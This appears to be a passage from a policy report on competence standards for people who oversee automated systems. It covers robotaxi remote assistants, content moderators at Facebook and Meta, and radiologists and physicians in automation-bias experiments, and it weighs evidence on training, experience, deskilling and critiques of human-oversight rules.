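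The ordinance applies only to people who steer. For vehicles that drive themselves, Germany has a separate role, the technical supervisor, who can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes and can switch the vehicle off. The job is more like giving approvals at May Mobility than driving at low speed for Tesla. Parliament created the role in 2021, and a 2022 ordinance, the AFGBV, set the qualifications, including a background in engineering or as a certified technician. The legal terms may soon change. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, Damm (2026), who heads the federal motor transport authority, supported a government bill that would align the law's vocabulary for automated driving with international usage.

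An engineering qualification is good evidence that a supervisor can understand the system, but poor evidence that they can tell a parked school bus from one that is loading children. California, by contrast, requires a driving licence for similar work and leaves technical knowledge to the company's own course. The German rule suits a small pilot project in which a supervisor may have to diagnose a fault. It would be hard to justify for 70 people who mostly report whether a lane is blocked, and it would probably push companies to hire engineers who would find the work dull.

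### What Waymo requires of its own assistants

Waymo's requirements go well beyond California's. According to McNamara, applicants must have at least five years of clean driving history and pass a criminal background check, a drug test, and assessments of colour vision and spatial recognition. Staff in the Philippines need a licence that the Philippine authorities recognise and English at level B2 (upper intermediate) on the standard European scale. Waymo also trains them in the road rules where the cars drive.

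New assistants attend lectures on what the system can do, shadow experienced colleagues and practise on simulations that replay real events. They then work on the live tools under supervision. An instructor evaluates them at each level, and they take a separate certification test for each type of request. An assistant's account gives access only to the features that person is certified to use, and assistants cannot change this themselves. All assistants must recertify every six months.

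The replayed events come closest to testing the skill that a driving licence does not cover. A candidate sees what an earlier assistant saw and gives an answer, which the company can mark against what happened. If Waymo followed its own policy, the assistant in Novi had passed a test of this kind for the question about the school bus, but the NTSB has not yet reported whether this was the case. One mistake is little evidence of how good the test is. Waymo has not published a pass rate or the number of wrong answers per thousand requests, either of which would be more informative.

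Waymo tests a random 45% of its assistants for drugs and alcohol every three months. If each selection is independent, an assistant has about a 9% chance (0.55⁴) of not being selected in a year, so roughly nine in ten will face at least one random test. Tesla also tests at random. May Mobility relies more on self-reporting. It asks assistants before every shift whether they are rested and sober, and a manager also assesses each of them. The manager's check matters more, because a tired employee who needs the money may not answer honestly.

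Companies differ most in how they manage fatigue. Remote assistants at Aurora work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. A typical shift at Waymo lasts nine hours. Tesla's staff spend about seven and a half hours at the screen and work no more than five days in a row. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Each company says it manages fatigue carefully, and each may be right, since a person who answers a question every few minutes tires differently from one who watches constantly. But their practices vary so much that they are unlikely to all be working from the same evidence.

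Waymo and Aurora also treat mistakes differently. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after an error and restores it after remedial training. Aurora investigates what caused the error and may change its tools or procedures instead of blaming the person. Waymo's approach removes careless assistants quickly, but it gives staff a reason to keep quiet about near misses, although logging and audits limit how much they could hide. Waymo also measures both the speed and accuracy with which assistants handle requests, and pressure to work faster could make them less accurate.

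Few companies directly test whether staff know the area where the vehicles drive. Zoox gives extra training when its service area expands. Tesla prefers applicants who have driven for ride-hailing services and know local traffic law, although its team in Palo Alto, California, also serves as a backup for cars in Austin. Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. May Mobility strongly prefers people with a degree in a related field, which brings it closest to the German model of a technical supervisor.

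The table compares the legal rules with Waymo's policy for its assistants.

| | California: remote driver | California: remote assistant | Germany: remote driver | Waymo's policy for assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Road rules** | Licence held for three years | Valid licence | European licence held for three years | Valid licence |
| **The system** | Company test for each task | Company test for each type of request | Company training in 11 topics | Company test for each type of request, with recertification every six months |
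| **The place** | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Practice in the conditions of the actual job | Training in local road rules |
| **Fitness** | A company plan for fatigue; hours limits and drug tests for heavy vehicles only | Nothing specific | Medical standard for carrying passengers, plus hearing and screen vision | Colour vision, spatial recognition, and random drug and alcohol tests |
| **Record** | At most one point, no at-fault injury crash, ten years without a drink or drug driving conviction | Nothing specific | At most three points | Five clean years |

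Waymo's standards are the only ones in the table that the company can change at will. It could drop the colour vision test or the requirement for a five-year clean record without breaking California's rules. Most of the information about company practice comes from the letters to Markey, in which the companies had an incentive to describe their standards favourably, though TÜV SÜD's audit did cover Waymo's training.

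A careful company loses very little if the law requires what it already does. The benefit goes to people who share the road with a less careful company, perhaps a new one short of money, with ten cars and three assistants. California could write a record check and a fatigue plan into section 227.40 without changing much at the seven companies that answered Markey.

### Whether assistants need a driving licence

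California requires every assistant to hold a driving licence before training begins, the only qualification it requires of all of them at that stage. Six of the seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey investigated require a US licence from all or nearly all of their remote staff. His office calls a licence "a foundational safety regulation" that ensures a minimum standard of competence. On this view, assistants should meet the most basic requirement for drivers because they also influence what a vehicle does on public roads.

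Requiring a driving licence has other advantages. It costs companies almost nothing, because most adults who apply already have one. Licence holders usually have some experience of traffic, which helps them guess what a cyclist or an impatient driver will do next. A court can also take away an assistant's licence, and the assistant must then stop work.

Interiano gave a more practical reason for Aurora's requirement, saying that a licence lets the company look up an applicant's driving record and reject people with a history of serious offences. Because Aurora does check these records, the licence is useful to it whatever it proves about skill. This is a weaker defence of California's rule, because section 227.40 requires assistants to have a licence but does not require anyone to check their driving records.

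The main objection to relying on a driving licence is that the test examines the wrong skills. Much of it covers steering, parking, checking mirrors and other car-handling tasks that an assistant doesn't perform. It doesn't test whether someone can judge distance through a camera or spot a stop arm in a picture from a moving vehicle. A licence is also only a rough guide to local knowledge. Markey's office objects that the rules of the road abroad will almost certainly differ from American ones. The rules also differ between American states, though to a smaller extent. An assistant in Michigan can answer questions from cars in Texas without having taken a Texas test.

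The Austin case is weak evidence for this objection. Waymo requires all its assistants to have a licence, so the person in Novi presumably had one and still made the mistake. But licensed drivers make mistakes every day, and few people conclude that licences are useless. A minimum standard only has to exclude some of the people who would do worse.

A stronger objection is that the rule unfairly excludes some people. According to a note in a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a few of Motional's assistants have no driving licence because a physical disability prevented them from getting one. Someone who cannot press a brake pedal may be excellent at interpreting a street scene on a screen, and remote assistance ought to suit them very well because it involves only the part of driving they can do. Markey's office accepts that employing them is "markedly different" from Waymo's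 use of people with foreign licences, and its report concludes only that assistants should "generally" have a US licence.

California's Section 227.40, however, makes no exception for disability, so if Motional ran driverless cars in the state, these employees could not assist them. There is no sign that they do the job badly. Motional told Markey that its assistants had never played a part in a crash or near miss, but this is weak evidence because its cars usually have a person on board to supervise.

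Requiring a driving licence can also let through people who are unsuited to the work. Many colour-blind people drive legally because they can tell which traffic light is on by its position. The position may be harder to make out on a small or blurred camera image, and Waymo tests applicants' colour vision separately. Testing directly for an ability the job needs is fairer and more accurate than relying on a licence that measures something else.

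The best argument for keeping the licence requirement is the examiner's independence, more than the driving skill being tested. In California, companies design and mark every other test that an assistant takes, so the licence is the only qualification from an examiner with no stake in staffing the company. If the state abolished the requirement without replacing it, the public would depend entirely on companies to certify their own staff.

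So the requirement is worth keeping as the normal rule, with an exception for some assistants. It should stay absolute for remote drivers, since they drive. For assistants, California could accept a pass in the written part of the state's driving test from anyone whose disability prevents them from taking the practical part. Applicants would still have to prove to an independent examiner that they know the road rules, and they would still need the company's certificate for each type of request. They would have no driving record to check, but the state already allows companies to hire assistants without anyone reading their records.

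## Language and local knowledge as qualifications in content moderation

Content moderators have no equivalent of the driving licence. A platform or its contractor decides what they need to know, and the most basic requirement is that they understand the posts they review. Robotaxis are too new to show what happens when many overseers lack that kind of knowledge, but content moderation has a record of more than ten years. Its worst failures came during armed conflicts, when a misread post could do the most harm.

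### How a post reaches a reviewer, and how it goes astray

Before anyone opens a post, the platform's software labels it with a language, a policy area such as hate speech or terrorism, and a market, which is a country or group of countries that the company handles together. The routing system then looks for a team with matching labels. At a centre in Kuala Lumpur that the consulting firm Accenture ran for Facebook, each team covered particular Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018).

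Routing can fail even if every reviewer is well trained. A post's language label may be wrong or too broad. "Arabic", for example, covers dialects that differ enough for a fluent speaker from one country to misread a joke or a threat from another. Sometimes the label is right but no reviewer speaks the language. Before Facebook's contractor in Manila had any Burmese speakers, English-speaking staff there received posts from Myanmar. One of them told Reuters that they would reply "I don't know the language" and leave the problem to Facebook. That was the correct answer, and any system that counts decisions per hour should make it easy to give.

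A case can also reach the right reviewer with the important part missing, and then even fluency in the language may not help. Activists in Myanmar complained to Facebook about a photograph of an aid worker, posted with a comment calling him a traitor to the nation. Facebook replied that the photo broke no rules. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the user had reported only the photo, not the comment above it.

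### Burmese-speaking reviewers at Facebook

In 2014 Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. In 2015 it had about four for 7.3 million active users in Myanmar, or one reviewer for every 1.8 million users. By June 2018 the Kuala Lumpur centre had about 60 people reviewing posts from Myanmar's 18 million users, or one reviewer for every 300,000.

Most of that hiring came too late, after some 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, had fled a military crackdown and a United Nations investigator had said that people were using Facebook to incite violence and hatred against them. Researchers and activists had been warning the company since 2013. When Myanmar's government began reporting posts to Facebook after deadly riots in 2014, Chris Tun, a consultant who had put the two in touch, found that the company could not handle Burmese text. "We had to translate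 it into English for them", Tun told Reuters.

Facebook later paid the consultancy BSR, which advises companies on human rights, to examine its role. BSR kept editorial control of the result, BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). It concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite offline violence, according to Meta's *Impact Assessment for Myanmar*. (Facebook's parent company took the name Meta in 2021.)

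In the early years the problem was a lack of competence, which hiring another thousand English speakers in Manila would not have fixed. After 2015 the company had found people who could do the work, and the problem was increasingly that it had far too few of them. Former reviewers in the region said they had often judged 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each. Facebook denied setting quotas.

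But more Burmese speakers could not have solved everything. In August 2018, when about 60 people were reviewing posts in Kuala Lumpur, Reuters and researchers at Berkeley still found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims, some of them six years old. The reviewers worked through a queue of mostly user reports rather than searching for hate speech themselves, and for years the reporting tool was in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak. Software did little to make up for this. Facebook's translation feature turned a Burmese call to kill every "kalar", a slur for Muslims, into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". The company said it used a different system to detect hate speech.

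By November 2018, Facebook had hired 99 native speakers to review posts from Myanmar (Facebook, 2018). A spokesperson told Frontier Myanmar, for its article *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*, that of the hate speech the company removed in the third quarter, it had found 63% before anyone reported it, up from 13% earlier. The new staff may have contributed to this increase, but Facebook was also changing its software at the time, and the figure does not separate the two effects. Because the figure is a share of what Facebook removed, it could also rise even if the amount of hate speech left online stayed the same.

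BSR had asked for a team that understood Myanmar and included people who write policy and build the product, as well as reviewers. This is sensible, because someone has to decide that a word has become a slur before a reviewer can enforce the decision. Local knowledge does not guarantee fairness, though, because in an ethnic conflict many people who know the slurs belong to the group that uses them. Facebook employed a Myanmar communications firm for work unrelated to moderation, and the firm's American head had publicly denied that the Rohingya faced ethnic cleansing, citing local journalists. Auditing a reviewer's decisions by target group might reveal a view like that, which a language test would not detect.

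### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Meta had many more Arabic speakers than it ever had Burmese speakers, so its failures during the May 2021 fighting between Israel and Hamas were of a different kind. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, asked for an independent study of whether Meta had treated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias. BSR published the study, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*, in September 2022.

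BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed some posts and wrongly left others up in both Arabic and Hebrew. Relative to the number of speakers in Israel and Palestine, Meta wrongly removed more Arabic posts than Hebrew ones. BSR gave two possible causes for Meta to investigate. The posts "may not have been routed" to reviewers who understood the dialect, and Meta's classifiers probably made more errors in Palestinian Arabic. BSR did not establish that reviewers couldn't read the posts, though people often cite the finding as proof of this. It also had no data on how many posts in each language broke the rules.

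The two causes may be linked, because the classifiers learned from reviewers' decisions and probably copied their misreadings of Palestinian Arabic. Wrong removals also put "strikes" on users' accounts, which could reduce how many people saw their later posts. Users kept these strikes unless they appealed successfully.

In the clearest case of missing local knowledge, an employee in Meta's outsourced services added #AlAqsa to a blocklist while copying names from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta then stopped showing the hashtag in search results. Al-Aqsa is also one of the holiest mosques in Islam, and Israeli police had entered it during prayers that same week. Almost any Arabic speaker would have spotted the problem. BSR recommended that Meta's own staff approve new terms before they take effect. When a decision affects millions of posts,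 having a second person approve it is probably a better safeguard than testing the first person's knowledge more strictly.

BSR noted that Hebrew is more standardised than Arabic and that most of its speakers live in Israel, so Meta's Hebrew reviewers were fluent and very likely to understand the context. Yet Meta left up more rule-breaking material in Hebrew than in Arabic, largely because it had no working Hebrew classifier for hostile speech and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the fighting. Cases then rose to as much as ten times the normal level on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language, a problem that a competence standard would not fix.

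Some of the wrongs that Palestinians complained of came from Meta's rules, so better staffing would not have prevented them. The rules banned praise of organisations that the United States lists as terrorist, with no exception for praising them as a government. Hamas, which governed Gaza, was on that list, so even a reviewer born in Gaza City with unlimited time would have had to remove some ordinary political posts.

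According to Lawfare, Meta said it would carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more. It was still assessing six, and it declined one, which was to fund research into counterterrorism law. BSR had advised Meta to "continue" improving how it routed Arabic by dialect and region, which suggests the company had accepted the problem before the report came out.

### "Appropriately qualified staff" in European law

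The Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms, comes close to setting a legal qualification for some of this work. Users can complain if a platform removes their post, closes their account or refuses to take down something they reported. Under Article 20(6), the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means. It must decide "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", though the act does not define "appropriately qualified".

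It is also unclear how much these staff must do. The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that a person need not look at every complaint. The DSA article requires "supervision", and the act's preamble calls for human review of complaint-handling *systems* rather than complaints.

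Their practical argument is about volume. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and if even a small fraction of those users complained, the reviewers would have time only to click "confirm". Griffin and Stallman would prefer a smaller, better-trained and better-paid group of experts who study representative samples and correct the system. They would keep a conversation with a real person for people who are about to lose their whole account. They also doubt that it serves anyone's dignity to have a badly treated worker on another continent glance at a post. (Moderators in Kenya have sued Meta over their treatment.)

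The practical argument is strong, but the legal one is weaker. The full wording of Article 20, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, applies both conditions to "the decisions" that platforms send to complainants. If a model decides a complaint and no person sees it, it is hard to say that the decision was not solely automated, even if an expert audits a sample of similar cases every month. Courts may still accept the looser reading, since the strict one would be so expensive to follow.

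On either reading, the supervisor needs to know the language. Someone who cannot read Latvian can check that a system answered a Latvian complaint on time, but not that the answer was right. "Appropriately qualified" therefore most naturally means qualified to assess the posts in question, including their dialect, though the wording leaves room for a platform to argue that it means qualified in the platform's policies.

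The act addresses local knowledge more directly in its rules on risk. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year the dangers their services create, including "specific regional or linguistic aspects" (Council of the EU, 2022). They must then take reasonable measures to reduce those dangers. Extra resources for moderation are one measure they may choose, so a platform with too few Maltese speakers could try to address the shortage another way. These rules don't cover risks in a country like Myanmar, since the assessment concerns risks in the EU.

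Germany used to have a more specific rule. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) required platforms to offer the people who handled complaints training and support in German at least every six months. Managers had to check the handling of complaints every month. Platforms also had to delete manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint. The explanatory notes to the bill, in a translation from the European Commission, give an estimate of at least 500,000 complaints a year across all networks.

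Facebook reported 500 complaints under the law for the second half of 2018, covering 1,048 alleged offences, and deleted or blocked 369 posts in response, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A team of 63 trained experts and lawyers handled the complaints alongside other work, which comes to about eight complaints per person in six months. A few months earlier, roughly the same number of people in Kuala Lumpur had been reviewing posts for the whole of Myanmar. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook also had ordinary reviewers for German posts, but it shows how much expertise a company will supply when a law with fines requires it.

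Germany repealed large parts of the NetzDG in May 2024 to make way for the Digital Services Act, according to its Federal Office of Justice. The repeal ended the duty to provide regular training in the language of the posts. The Digital Services Act covers many more countries but is vaguer about what the staff must know.

### Fewer reviewers and harder cases

Meta has relied on thousands of outside contractors for moderation, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use fewer of them over the next few years as AI systems did more of the work. By June, large language models had replaced about half of human review requests, and Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout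 is too fast*, which summarised a *Financial Times* report. Contractors are losing work first because Meta is not renewing some of its agreements with their employers, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

Meta says people will still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Its experts will also design, train and evaluate the AI systems. These jobs need different skills from a first reviewer's. A person who decides an appeal has to read an account's history, work out why the software acted and be willing to overrule it. A person who reports a threat to the police needs to judge whether the threat is real, and should know what the police in that country are likely to do with the reported person's name.

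If the software takes the easy cases, the cases left for reviewers will be harder on average, with more irony, more new slang and more people quoting hateful words to object to them. A reviewer who could once rely on a rulebook for most of the day will need to know the place a post comes from well. Fewer people may be able to learn this on the job, because many reviewers gained their experience on routine cases.

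Both of Meta's examples involve someone the platform has acted against or is about to. In Myanmar, by contrast, Facebook failed by leaving posts up, and the people those posts threatened had no account to win back. Meta's list isn't exhaustive, and in the EU people can also complain about posts that a platform refuses to remove. Elsewhere, it is less clear that a Burmese-speaking reviewer would ever see such a complaint. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from APC, a network of digital rights groups, argues that cuts to Meta's safety teams will harm users in the Global South most, given what has happened there before.

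### Can language models supply the missing knowledge?

One argument is that the old shortage of speakers no longer matters, because a language model can read Burmese at any hour and handle ten times the normal number of cases without new hiring. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages, and that they can adapt to regional code words and slang. Current models are far better at Burmese than the translation software that produced the "rainbow" error, and would be much better than an English speaker in Manila at reviewing a post from Myanmar.

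This addresses the problem of numbers well and would have helped with Hebrew in 2021. It does less for the problem of knowledge, because covering a language does not ensure that posts in it are judged correctly. Meta's announcement gives no error rate for any individual language. Its most impressive results concern scams, fake celebrity accounts and sexual solicitation, where patterns of behaviour often matter more than dialect.

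Meta has also said that in tests since March its models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations, according to The Decoder. These are averages, and an average says very little about a small language. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of cases wrong in every language, and a model gets 8.7% wrong overall, which is 13% fewer errors. If one language makes up 1% of cases, the model could get 30% of that language wrong, three times the human rate, and still reach the same average with an error rate of about 8.5% in the others. (The 13% is Meta's figure; the rest are invented.)

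Any error rate also depends on who decided the right answers. Meta's models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals. BSR's warning about the Arabic classifiers therefore still applies, and a test that used those same decisions as its answer key would count a mistake the models had learned from reviewers as correct. According to heise online, some Meta employees say that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that the company lacks good measures of their performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

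Someone who knows the language has to check the model by judging posts before seeing its answers. A second model is a poor substitute, since it may have been trained on much the same text and make the same mistakes. The checkers should speak the dialect and, where a conflict divides its speakers, come from more than one side. They should take separate samples of removed posts and of reported posts that stayed up, because a random sample of everything on the platform would contain very little hate speech.

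Checking a sample of removed posts is much less work than moderating. If the error rate is about 10%, a random sample of 400 removed posts in one dialect would measure it to within roughly three percentage points. At three minutes a post, that takes one person 20 hours. The four Burmese speakers Facebook had in 2015 could not have kept up with 7.3 million users, but they could have done a check of this size every week. Companies can therefore afford to keep qualified speakers even for small languages, if they do so before the contracts run out and the people who know the work have left.

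## Whether qualified overseers catch more mistakes

A reviewer who cannot read Burmese will not find the mistakes in a model's Burmese decisions, and hardly anyone disputes that. But competence standards usually ask for more than the bare ability to do the work. They ask for years of experience, a training course or a certificate, and it is less obvious that these help. The argument for such standards runs as follows:

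1. Better qualified people catch more of a system's mistakes.
2. Competence standards put better qualified people in the job.
3. So competence standards prevent harm.

The conclusion also depends on overseers having enough time to find errors and enough authority to act before those errors cause harm.

Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can show a doctor a scan with a known diagnosis alongside a wrong suggestion. Doctors are a useful test case because their qualifications are about as demanding as any overseer's are likely to be.

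### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly.

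| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When given a wrong suggestion, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the grade right, but they still got it wrong more than half the time.

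The middle column shows that the three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. An employer who tested staff only on cases the machine handles well would therefore be unable to tell a novice from a veteran. A useful exam has to include many cases where the machine is wrong. Suppose it had 12, as in this experiment, and a pass mark of four. If the cases were independent and equally hard, a typical inexperienced reader would still pass about one time in five, and a typical very experienced reader would fail about one time in eight.

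*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, points out that real systems make far fewer mistakes than the experiment's 12 in 40, and that no patient depended on these readings. It's hard to say whether radiologists would catch a larger or smaller share of mistakes in practice, since rarer mistakes might make them more trusting, while real patients might make them more careful. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done alone.

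*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include that comparison. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 readings unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 of 30 with the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. These results favor expertise more than those of the mammography experiment, but with so few readers, one expert who was unusually unwilling to defer to the AI could account for much of the difference.

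When an AI misses a finding, it leaves nothing on the screen for the overseer to check, as a false alarm would. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten professional breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, using the AI lowered their median detection rate from 71% to 39%.

Remote assistants are even more likely to miss mistakes that the software does not flag, because most of them see a street only when the car sends a question about it. If the software makes a mistake with high confidence and sends no question, even a well-qualified assistant cannot catch it. Waymo's assistants may be less prone than the radiologists to defer to the machine, because they often get a question without a proposed answer. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin does not look like a case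 of excessive trust in a machine. An assistant at May Mobility who approves a manoeuvre proposed by the car is in much the same position as the radiologists.

### What a training course can do

Experience takes years to acquire, so standards often require a course instead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

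The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and statistical adjustment widened the gap to 14 points. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the advice, although doing so was optional.

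These averages probably understate the harm from bad advice, since half of the advice in the flawed group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the whole loss came from the other three, at about 28 points each. The trial used GPT-4o, which is old by now, but the model's age matters little because the researchers planted the errors deliberately. They were measuring how physicians respond to bad advice, not how often a model gives it.

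The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to mistakes. It does not show that training has no effect, because every participant had taken the course, as Sánchez notes, and physicians without it might have done even worse.

A companion trial is more encouraging about trained physicians, but it also trained all its participants, so it can't isolate the effect of training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports results for 58 physicians in Pakistan. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, did not test training and found almost no benefit from access to GPT-4 (76% against 74%). The difference between the trials can't simply be credited to the course, because the physicians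 in Pakistan scored much lower without the model and so had more to gain. To measure the effect of training, a trial would have to train only half the participants and then plant errors for all of them.

The content of the course may matter too. Sánchez reports an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. A course on the weaknesses of AI may therefore miss part of the problem, which is that people find it hard to keep their own judgement after hearing someone else's.

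There is fairly good evidence that expertise helps people resist wrong advice. But most competence standards for overseers rely on courses, and there is little evidence that a short course can supply that expertise.

### When the system is better than its overseer

An overseer's skill also has to be compared with the machine's. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments in which people and AI systems worked on a task together, and compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the machine. It measured the difference using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

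On average, the combinations did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better party would have done alone (−0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Working together improved the result where people were better than the AI, but made it worse where the AI was better.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. Still, the pattern is the same with a different technology and different experiments,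 which suggests that it depends a lot on how people use advice.

Competence standards can become outdated because they set a fixed level of skill while the system keeps improving. An overseer who was better than the system when they took the exam may be worse than it two years later, but still hold the same certificate and have the same power to overrule it.

Overseers can be useful even if a human and an AI system together score lower on average than the better of the two alone. An average counts every mistake equally, but deployers often want an overseer to catch the rare serious one. An overseer who needlessly interrupts ten harmless actions and stops one disaster may lower the average score and still be well worth employing. A company launching a new system also may not know in advance whether the human or the system will perform better, which researchers learn only after the experiment.

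The third reason is that the work can be divided. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways. But robotaxis already divide the work this way, and an ordinary person may be better than the car at answering the questions it sends, even if the car is the better driver overall. Competence tests should therefore use the kinds of scenes the software refers to people, and companies should update the tests as the software changes.

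### Skills that may fade

Overseers' skills may also decline. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, with nearly 28 years of experience on average, who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on certain days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

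Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After a few months of using it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. If the AI caused that drop, using it had weakened some of the skill they had built over decades of practice.

There are reasons to doubt the finding. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, although the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) objects that the paper does not report how long the doctors spent looking while withdrawing the instrument, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination also hardly changed, and these are arguably the adenomas that matter most.

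A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate after its removal was 36.3%, which was no real improvement on the first phase after adjusting for which doctors had done the examinations.

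The inexperienced doctors did better while the machine was helping them, but neither learned nor lost much in the long run. Their result is less reliable than the experienced doctors' because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors may still have lost a modest amount of skill, but a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, although the two studies counted slightly different things. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings reassuring.

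The Norwegian trial had the better design because the researchers planned it in advance and observed the same doctors with the AI and then without it. Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry but not an established fact. An employer can easily check for it by retesting people from time to time with the machine's suggestions turned off. Waymo already makes its assistants recertify every six months, so it would only need to include the right questions.

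### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found two faults.

Green argues that people cannot do what oversight policies ask of them. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges overruled the software that advised them on releasing defendants, but often to detain people it had recommended for release, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green thinks such failures are inherent in the job. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their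 own. Green writes that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

The policies also make bad systems look acceptable. Lawmakers approve a tool they would otherwise have rejected, because a person will have the last word. When the tool fails, that person takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the department disciplined them. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they, not the detectives, chose to use such a system.

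If Green is right, a competence standard could even do harm, because the public would find review by a certified professional more reassuring than review by someone with no stated qualifications, even if the professional caught few mistakes.

The usual reply is that overseers fail because of how organisations set up the work, and that better design, more time and real authority would change the result. Green partly agrees. For example, it helps to have people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Green thinks experiments have yet to settle how far such measures can go.

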